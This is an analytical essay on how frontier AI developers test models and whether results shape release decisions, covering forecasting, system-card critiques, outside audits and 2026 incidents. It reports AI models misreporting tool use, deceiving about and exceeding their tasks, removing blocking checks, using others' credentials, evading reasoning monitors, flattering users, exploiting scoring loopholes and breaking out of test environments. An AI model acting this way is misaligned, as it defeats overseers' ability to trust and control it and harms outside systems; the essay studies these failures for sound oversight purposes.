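Hacking tests have nevertheless given early warning of real attacks. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit every buffer overflow in one benchmark once testers gave it better tools. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude to carry out most of the operation. By September 2026, criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns.

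The sequence fits the view that rising scores on hacking tests signal future danger, but doesn't prove it. The early test and the later attacks involved different models, and a benchmark of software flaws can't predict how many groups will attack or how often they will succeed. Still, there is good reason to expect hacking tests to predict more than biology exams do, because a model can carry out a computer attack itself, with much the same tools as in the test, while a model assisting a virologist needs a person to do the lab work. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that models can use their hacking skills outside a test.

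### Forecasting from real conversations

A developer can forecast rates of ordinary misbehaviour before release and check them afterwards. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind became the forecast. After release, the researchers graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

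They compared the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time. The usual tests did so 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. These figures cover only forbidden content, because the usual tests didn't include the other faults. Across all 20 kinds of fault, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of such changes.

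The forecast rates also correlated closely with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are far more common than others, and a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change could also get most of them roughly right. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with that assumption for GPT-5.4. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 faults, but not on average. Its advantage was clearer among the faults whose rates had changed by at least half, where it was more accurate for eight of 11. Developers most need forecasts for the faults whose rates will change, but they don't know beforehand which ones those are.

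The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated set-up and the real product. They estimate that if they had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found in retrospect that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is one success with a fairly common fault, so it gives only limited assurance about other faults.

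The simulated conversations largely avoided the problem of evaluation awareness. On all three measures, GPT-5.2's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Avoiding the problem is harder with agents, whose work depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model use the real ones could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated continuations mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator copies of the code and records of earlier responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance. But OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* that better models will notice smaller inconsistencies.

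Outside evaluators could use a weaker version of the method to roughly check a company's claims about its chatbot. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time. Nobody has shown that the same data would work for agents or for other companies' models.

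All these forecasts also depend on someone detecting misbehaviour after release. Zhang and colleagues had Claude assess each of its own conversations as soon as it had replied. On one model, this caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. A developer who relied on the older monitors would have undercounted misuse, and might have judged a forecast accurate when it was too low.

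Rare disasters are the hardest to forecast this way. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so OpenAI also uses AI auditors that keep changing a task until the model misbehaves. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data. The developer can try to fix such failures once they are found, but still doesn't know how often they would occur in ordinary use.

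## Do the companies' published results support their safety conclusions?

Even when a test is sound, the developer still has to explain why the score means the model is safe enough to release. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Besides the weak elicitation already described, he found that the companies seldom explained why their results meant the models weren't dangerous, even though the models did well on many of the tests.

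### From scores to conclusions

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices enough to reach its High threshold in biology. It published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3, its leading model that spring. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish between models or rule anything out. AI Lab Watch read the other three as showing that o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI's later figures for correcting faulty protocols, given above, were less impressive. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think that expert-level answers wouldn't help a novice enough, but it didn't give them or say what result would have changed its mind.

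OpenAI did name a criterion for hacking. It said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. But Deep Research, its research agent, solved 70 per cent of them without internet access, and OpenAI didn't say how much success would be sufficient.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" in making a weapon. This conclusion seems to rest on the open-ended red teaming that the company mentioned, but readers couldn't see those results. The company published only the scores from six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. On hacking, Stein-Perlman thought Gemini's scores were low enough to make the company's conclusion plausible, though Google DeepMind hadn't said what score would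 have worried it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4. It couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards to that model, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It judged that Sonnet 4 didn't need them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers ten sets of tests in this area, many with numerical thresholds. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests had settled the question. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but since Opus 4 might already have been capable enough to need ASL-3, a somewhat weaker model could have needed it too.

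Anthropic's account of hacking was also hard to follow. Opus 4 solved the one easy network challenge and one of the three medium ones, while the earlier Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. On three larger simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them. Anthropic's one explicit argument, given less prominence, was that a model that can't exploit faulty programs in these exercises is unlikely to help experts with real attacks, because real software is more complex and changes quickly. Stein-Perlman wanted this kind of reasoning for the other tests.

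His most awkward example concerns LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it called its version of the test saturated and wrote that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". In a rule-out evaluation, a model must do badly before the company concludes that it lacks a dangerous ability. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic used LAB-Bench again and stated that the new models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier verdict. Anthropic may have changed its mind for a good reason, but a reader who saw only the second report would have given the result too much weight.

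### What the reports leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) took a more systematic approach than Stein-Perlman. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they compared the chemical and biological sections of the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write. STREAM has 28 criteria, which cover the threat a test addresses, how it was made and graded, elicitation, results, comparison with people, and interpretation. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, and the researchers counted 23 in their overall tally.

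For most tests, two researchers separately judged whether the company had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then settled their differences and invited the companies to object. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. A company that combined the best practices of all three companies would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including 8 fully.

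No company met the other seven. The most important omissions were an example question, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers saw modest progress. Reed and colleagues also compared it with published scores for human experts, and found that Gemini did better on three of the six tests and about the same on the rest. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, which gives the model an advantage, but the comparison still makes the company's reassuring conclusion harder to accept without an explanation.

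These were among the most detailed reports available, so the study probably overstates how much the industry as a whole discloses. The study also assessed only disclosure, so a company's safety conclusion could be right or wrong regardless of how many criteria its report met.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, looked at a wider range of omissions. They took 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside testers, and scored each on nine items from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive).

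| Item | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication of the findings | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions behind the test | 0.56 |
| Testers' access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (how someone chose and paid the testers) | 0.15 |

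The overall average was 0.86. Only seven reports gave any information about access, and only three about how the testers were selected or paid. None of those three came from METR or the UK AI Security Institute, so companies selling AI weren't the only ones to leave this out. The scores measure only thoroughness. A report could get full marks for review if its publisher acknowledged that nobody had reviewed the work and explained why.

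A company can also explain its reasoning in advance, in its frontier safety framework. If the framework states which results count as dangerous, readers can check the system card against it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that this is rarely possible. The researchers, from the risk-management group SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54.

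All twelve frameworks scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without giving a clear reason. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

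The percentages measure the companies against aviation and nuclear power, a demanding standard because those industries have had decades to develop their rules. The researchers also scored whether a written commitment existed rather than how good it was, and a company may do more in practice than it promises. But vague wording directly affects system cards, because if nobody has defined an unacceptable result, a company can report almost any result and still conclude that the risk is acceptable.

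### When models pass the tests

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it can't do anything very dangerous. According to Lawrence Chan of METR in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, in January 2025, companies implicitly relied on low scores to justify safety. A model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but this argument works only while models keep failing such tests.

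By then, models were passing the tests. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 per cent on the benchmark's questions about fixing laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that within a year companies would no longer be able to argue that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. Companies would then have to show that their safeguards could stop a dangerous model from doing harm, and Chan thought they were "not at all" ready for that.

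A saturated test can also hide progress. Reed and colleagues describe two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. The test's makers later used a harder version in which a model had to select every correct choice. On that version o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35, a difference that OpenAI's result did not show.

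Two system cards from 2026 show what evidence a company uses when a model's test scores are too high to rule out a dangerous capability. In February, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, its threshold for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Low enough scores on short tasks would have easily ruled this out, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoffs Anthropic had set. The decision was therefore "primarily informed by qualitative impressions of model capabilities for complex, long-horizon tasks", together with a survey of 16 employees. The company wrote that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job with current or near-future tools.

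METR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's employee survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The main question was whether the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 40 per cent chance would have chosen the same answer as one who saw no chance. Anthropic told respondents at the start of the survey that it would use the results to decide whether to rule out the next safety level. Five employees first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted only those five for clarification. One of them never directly answered the question.

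METR also found a gap in the argument, which a better survey wouldn't close. A model might speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating the job, for example if it did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research. The threshold is meant to catch the danger of such a speed-up.

Anthropic did not rely on the survey alone. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from a misaligned model. Anthropic already had the security, and it prepared a report on sabotage risks so that its compliance wouldn't depend on such a subjective judgement. An error in the survey would therefore matter less than it first appears. The company also admitted that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software used to evaluate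 it.

The second card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers a model that did cross a threshold. It rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, the model "can find previously unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them" across a wide range of well-defended targets with little human direction. OpenAI had described the evidence two days earlier in *Path to Astra*. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but its training data might have included the answers, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a widely used program for running web code. Astra did far better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

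This evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion much better than the survey supported Anthropic's, mainly because OpenAI was claiming that a dangerous ability was present, and working attacks are strong evidence of that. The formal definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described only a few, but if it judged too quickly, it erred on the side of caution.

It is harder to show that Astra was nevertheless safe to release. OpenAI argued that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The model's refusals are only one safeguard, alongside classifiers, account checks and limited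 access. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement what refusal rate would have been low enough to delay the release.

One of those safeguards is OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's written reasoning for signs that it is about to exceed its instructions. But in the card, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. The company answered that Astra violated restrictions less often in its alignment tests. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded on the limits of those tests, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

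Anthropic has also supported its safety conclusions by comparing new models with ones it had already assessed. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was no more dangerous in chemistry and biology than Mythos 5, and applied the same protections as for Opus 4.8. It ruled out the AI research threshold for Claude Sonnet 5 because the model scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. This argument resembles the one about Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but is sounder, since Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be below that threshold. Comparing models avoids repeating expensive work, but it makes several releases depend on one assessment. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it may also be wrong about the models it compared with Mythos 5.

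### How far the criticism holds

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, because an example question about a pathogen or a full account of how testers got round a model's refusals might help an attacker. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest either blacking out the sensitive words, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, or showing the full details to a third party who can vouch for them publicly. METR's review shows that the second approach can work, since Anthropic gave METR's reviewers the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though the company didn't veto it or remove anything.

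But security doesn't explain every omission. The human scores missing from the Gemini report were already public or would soon be. An attacker would also learn very little from knowing that a score of, say, 80 per cent would have changed a company's conclusion.

Some companies do state such conditions. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) discusses OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-4o could change people's political opinions. OpenAI registered its thresholds in advance and rated the model's speech low risk and its text just over the threshold for medium. Anthropic has published thresholds for individual tests since at least Claude 4. But Samadi notes that OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to "holistic" judgement, and that Anthropic now concedes in its scaling policy that it can't specify in advance exactly which evaluations will determine its decisions.

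Opus 4.6 shows that a stated condition may settle little. The model roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set, and Anthropic still concluded that it was below the threshold. This is consistent, because a high score on a rule-out test proves only that the company can't use that test to show the model is below the threshold. But readers could tell from the published scores only when Anthropic would need a different argument, not what would make that argument fail. Reed and colleagues want companies to publish, in advance, an indicative set of results that would suggest a much higher risk. Companies wouldn't have to bind themselves to fixed scores, but they would revise the set openly if they learned more.

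A conclusion may be right even if the company doesn't explain it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, even though it found the company's evidence inadequate. METR relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from those months when it released the model.

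OpenAI's conclusion about o3 also looks better in hindsight. The Boston laboratory trial, whose participants could use o3, found no clear benefit for novices, though it was too small to rule out a substantial one. OpenAI had also claimed that its models were close to the High level in biology. That is at least consistent with a Fortune (2025) report, published ten days after Stein-Perlman's review, that the company expected some of its next models to reach that level.

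Stein-Perlman's criticism still holds despite these cases because it concerns what readers could know at the time. A reader or regulator who had only the o3 report could not tell whether the judgement was sound or lucky. A company that gets used to releasing models on unexplained judgements also has no obvious way to notice when a judgement is wrong.

Reporting has become more open since 2025, when Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were growing more detailed. In the 2026 cards, Anthropic admits that it relied heavily on a staff survey, and OpenAI says that it dropped two tests of resistance to hidden instructions because recent models had saturated them. Anthropic failed to do this with LAB-Bench. Both companies also publish more of their doubts. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic training make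 known chemical or biological weapons but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Nobody seems to have rescored the 2026 reports against STREAM, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability have become weaker because the tests that once supported them no longer rule much out. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that its system for deciding had broken down and every other company's was worse. Five months later, in *Claude Opus 5*, he complained that the tests of autonomy were still fully saturated and that he saw no sign of anyone fixing them.

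## Do results change what companies do?

How well a company explains its conclusions doesn't show whether its tests affected its decisions, so researchers have to look at what companies did after a result came in. The largest attempt to do this so far is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, published it on 18 November 2026. It covers only tests by outsiders.

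### Responses to outside findings

The four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, then narrowed them down.

| Stage | Findings | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | A distinct finding about a frontier model |
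| Adverse findings | 211 | An empirical result about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own published frameworks |
| Significant risks | 179 | The finding also meets criteria for significant risk that the researchers set beforehand |
| No adequate public response | 154 | The company documented no specific and proportionate response |

To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. By this standard, companies failed to respond adequately to 154 of the 179 significant-risk findings, or 86.0 per cent.

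An American government audit released on the same day shows how demanding the rule is. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), they got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing each, and obtained usable information for an attack with explosives or on the electrical grid. All four companies replied in writing and described their work to strengthen safeguards. Under the Belfer researchers' rule, such a reply would count only if the company named a particular change and said that the GAO's tests had led to it. The GAO also withheld its prompts from the public report, so other testers can't repeat them to check whether the companies have fixed the weaknesses.

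The 86 per cent figure applies only to the 179 findings, which make up 16 per cent of the 1,120. The other findings weren't adverse by the researchers' rules or didn't meet their criteria for significant risk, so a company may have had no reason to act on them.

The main limitation is that a company may respond without documenting it. It might retrain a model after an outside tester reports a fault and never mention the tester. A confidential contract may prevent both sides from describing what changed. If the company also found the fault itself, it would have little reason to credit anyone else.

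Unreported responses would have to be common, though, for companies to have dealt with even half of the 179 findings. Companies would need to have quietly fixed 65 of the 154 findings with no documented response, or about two in five. Outsiders can't rule that out. The 25 documented responses are also somewhat uncertain, because a company can credit an outsider for a change it had already planned. The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is "limited public evidence that frontier AI developers consistently respond" in ways that others can attribute and verify.

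Casper co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and, with Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which calls for rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies. His views on the wider question are no reason to distrust the counts, but researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a response was "proportionate", and a stricter or looser reading would change the figure.

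The study also documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 per cent, but only one case involved binding action. The 19 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 14 per cent for companies, because it also includes the 32 adverse findings that didn't meet the criteria for significant risk.

Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that companies would respond more consistently if AI had similar formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. In American transport, for example, when the National Transportation Safety Board sends a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, even if it refuses the recommendation. A similar rule for AI companies would also make the next version of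 the Belfer study much easier to interpret, because if researchers found no response, they would know the company hadn't given one.

### Decisions that followed from tests

The Belfer study leaves out the tests that companies run on their own models, and its counts can't show why a company acted. Individual decisions give a better idea of a company's reasons. The table lists the main decisions from 2025 and 2026 and the most plausible cause of each, judging by what the company said, when it acted and what else was happening.

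| Decision | Main cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Internal tests | Release with added protection |
| Limits on work with GPT-6 Astra and on its hacking abilities (August and September 2026) | Internal tests | Delay and restricted access |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Internal tests, after a series of incidents | Cancelled release |
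| Release of a GPT-4o update (April 2025) | Favourable user trials, despite testers' doubts | Release of a faulty model |
| Withdrawal of that update (April 2025) | Users' complaints | Return to the earlier version |
| End of Anthropic's pause pledge (February 2026) | Competition and politics, with doubts about the tests | Weaker commitment |
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic (July to September 2026) | Incidents | Delayed training |

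Anthropic's decision to require stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example of a test making a difference, because no accident or scandal came before it. In one trial from the Claude 4 system card, people drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 per cent on average with Opus 4, 42 per cent with the weaker Sonnet 4, and 25 per cent without either. The safeguards included classifiers that screen conversations for help with such weapons, and closer protection of the model's weights. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4 the same tests and released it without these requirements, so the results very probably influenced the decision.

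But Anthropic gave up fairly little by making this decision. It had been preparing the safeguards for some time, they affected few ordinary users, and the launch went ahead. Eight days earlier, the company had also narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A threshold protects people less if the company can relax the required safeguards just before a model reaches it.

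OpenAI gave up more in its decisions about Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company decided after a few days of tests and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it began pausing parts of the work within a day. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so it is hard to know how much of the caution was due to the tests.

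OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives enough detail to distinguish some of the measures. OpenAI now required monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which a model used tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, as a direct result of the test, it added a rule for Astra alone, requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools for any purpose. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

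The Critical rating also affected how OpenAI released Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, OpenAI attributed the stronger protections against harmful hacking to the rating. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

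Some of this would have happened anyway, because OpenAI had been strengthening its safeguards against hacking with every launch since February. But a company has little commercial reason to delay its best model or annoy its customers, and the restrictions fit the particular danger the tests had revealed. Without the option to restrict Astra, OpenAI would have had to withhold a generally useful model or give everyone its hacking abilities.

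### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

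These were propensity evaluations, which testers find harder to interpret than capability tests, yet OpenAI still based its decision on them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the model had overcome its predecessor's "laziness", so OpenAI was giving up a product that was better in at least one respect. The news also came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic launched a rival model. If OpenAI had run the tests only for publicity, it would hardly have chosen this result or this moment.

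But the company also faced other pressures. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called for slower AI development, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Releasing a model with known problems of deception would have been unusually embarrassing. OpenAI learned of the fault from its tests, but these events may explain why it was unwilling to release the model anyway. To judge whether it would have released the same model a year earlier, outsiders would need to know the model's scores and the threshold the company applied then.

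The cancellation was also more of a delay. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, and by December an outside company had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan, a start-up that tracks risks in AI models, found that Astra exploited loopholes in the scoring 0.8 per cent of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the faults that led it to shelve GPT-6.1, because a model that rarely exploits scoring loopholes can still exceed its authority on other tasks.

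### When the numbers favoured release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers had reservations. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its usual evaluations had looked good, and so had trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tested for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague impression against favourable numbers, and it released the new version.

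OpenAI acted on test results, but those tests didn't measure the update's sycophancy. People often enjoy flattery, so a test based on what users like could make a sycophantic model look better. The testers' impressions were more informative, although nobody had turned them into a score. OpenAI then withdrew the update because of the public reaction.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it had only rough measures or testers' impressions of them and the user trials looked good. Its decision about GPT-6.1, 17 months later, is consistent with that promise. An evaluation that misses a problem can therefore still affect later decisions, if the company works out what the test missed and changes how it approves models.

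### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or deployment if a model's abilities outgrew the safeguards the company had ready, which would have made some test results binding. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

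Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped alone, less careful companies would carry on and might set the pace of AI development, which could make the world less safe. Governments had been slower to act on AI safety than it had hoped. A single company probably couldn't provide some of the safeguards that the old policy required for very capable models, especially protection against the best-equipped state hackers. Anthropic had also found its thresholds more ambiguous than it expected, because it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one.

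The last reason is a serious admission about evaluations, because a company can't easily bind itself to a test result if the test doesn't give a clear answer. Earlier that month, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold. But an ambiguous result doesn't have to lead to a weaker rule. With Opus 4, Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason to apply the stricter safeguards.

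The argument about competition would apply even if the tests were perfect. In the invented example, an error-free test is worthless because the company will launch its model whatever it learns. Anthropic's position is less extreme, since an alarming result can still lead it to add safeguards or improve security. But if a rival is close behind, the policy no longer commits the company to stopping. Barnes hoped companies could relieve this competitive pressure by agreeing on their responses in advance, but they had made no binding agreement.

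Other companies were also loosening their policies. In July 2026, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly retreated from some safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) acknowledged that companies had published fuller frameworks but said these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute also warned that public commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were a poor guide to what each company did.

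A company can also do more than a weak commitment requires. Anthropic paused some of its training within about six months of dropping its promise to pause.

### Incidents and training pauses

The pauses of 2026 followed incidents. As soon as OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or reach the internet. It checked each task before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

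OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause differ slightly. On 18 August it mentioned both the attack and Astra's test results. On 1 September it linked the pause to the attack and said the purpose was to strengthen its training infrastructure. The attack is the better explanation because it exposed weaknesses in that infrastructure. Astra's results probably mattered more to the longer delay of the largest run, which was meant to produce future versions of Astra.

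Anthropic responded in a similar way after finding that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models after an agent bypassed its internet filters and contacted a public chatbot. The pause was still in force when the company shelved GPT-6.1.

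In his July 2024 thread, Ngo predicted that model releases, demonstrations and "warning shots" (alarming events that fall short of a catastrophe) would usually do much more than evaluations to make people act. Events in the summer of 2026 mostly support this prediction. OpenAI changed how it handled one family of models in response to Astra's test results, but the Hugging Face attack led it to change how it ran frontier models throughout its research. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been testing hacking ability for years, but they tightened the isolation of their own tests only after models had escaped.

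Incidents also created more demand for evaluations. NPR reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with third-party evaluators after the incidents. In November, OpenAI announced that the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its internal models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the limits on their access, but OpenAI had at least agreed to let them examine more than finished products.

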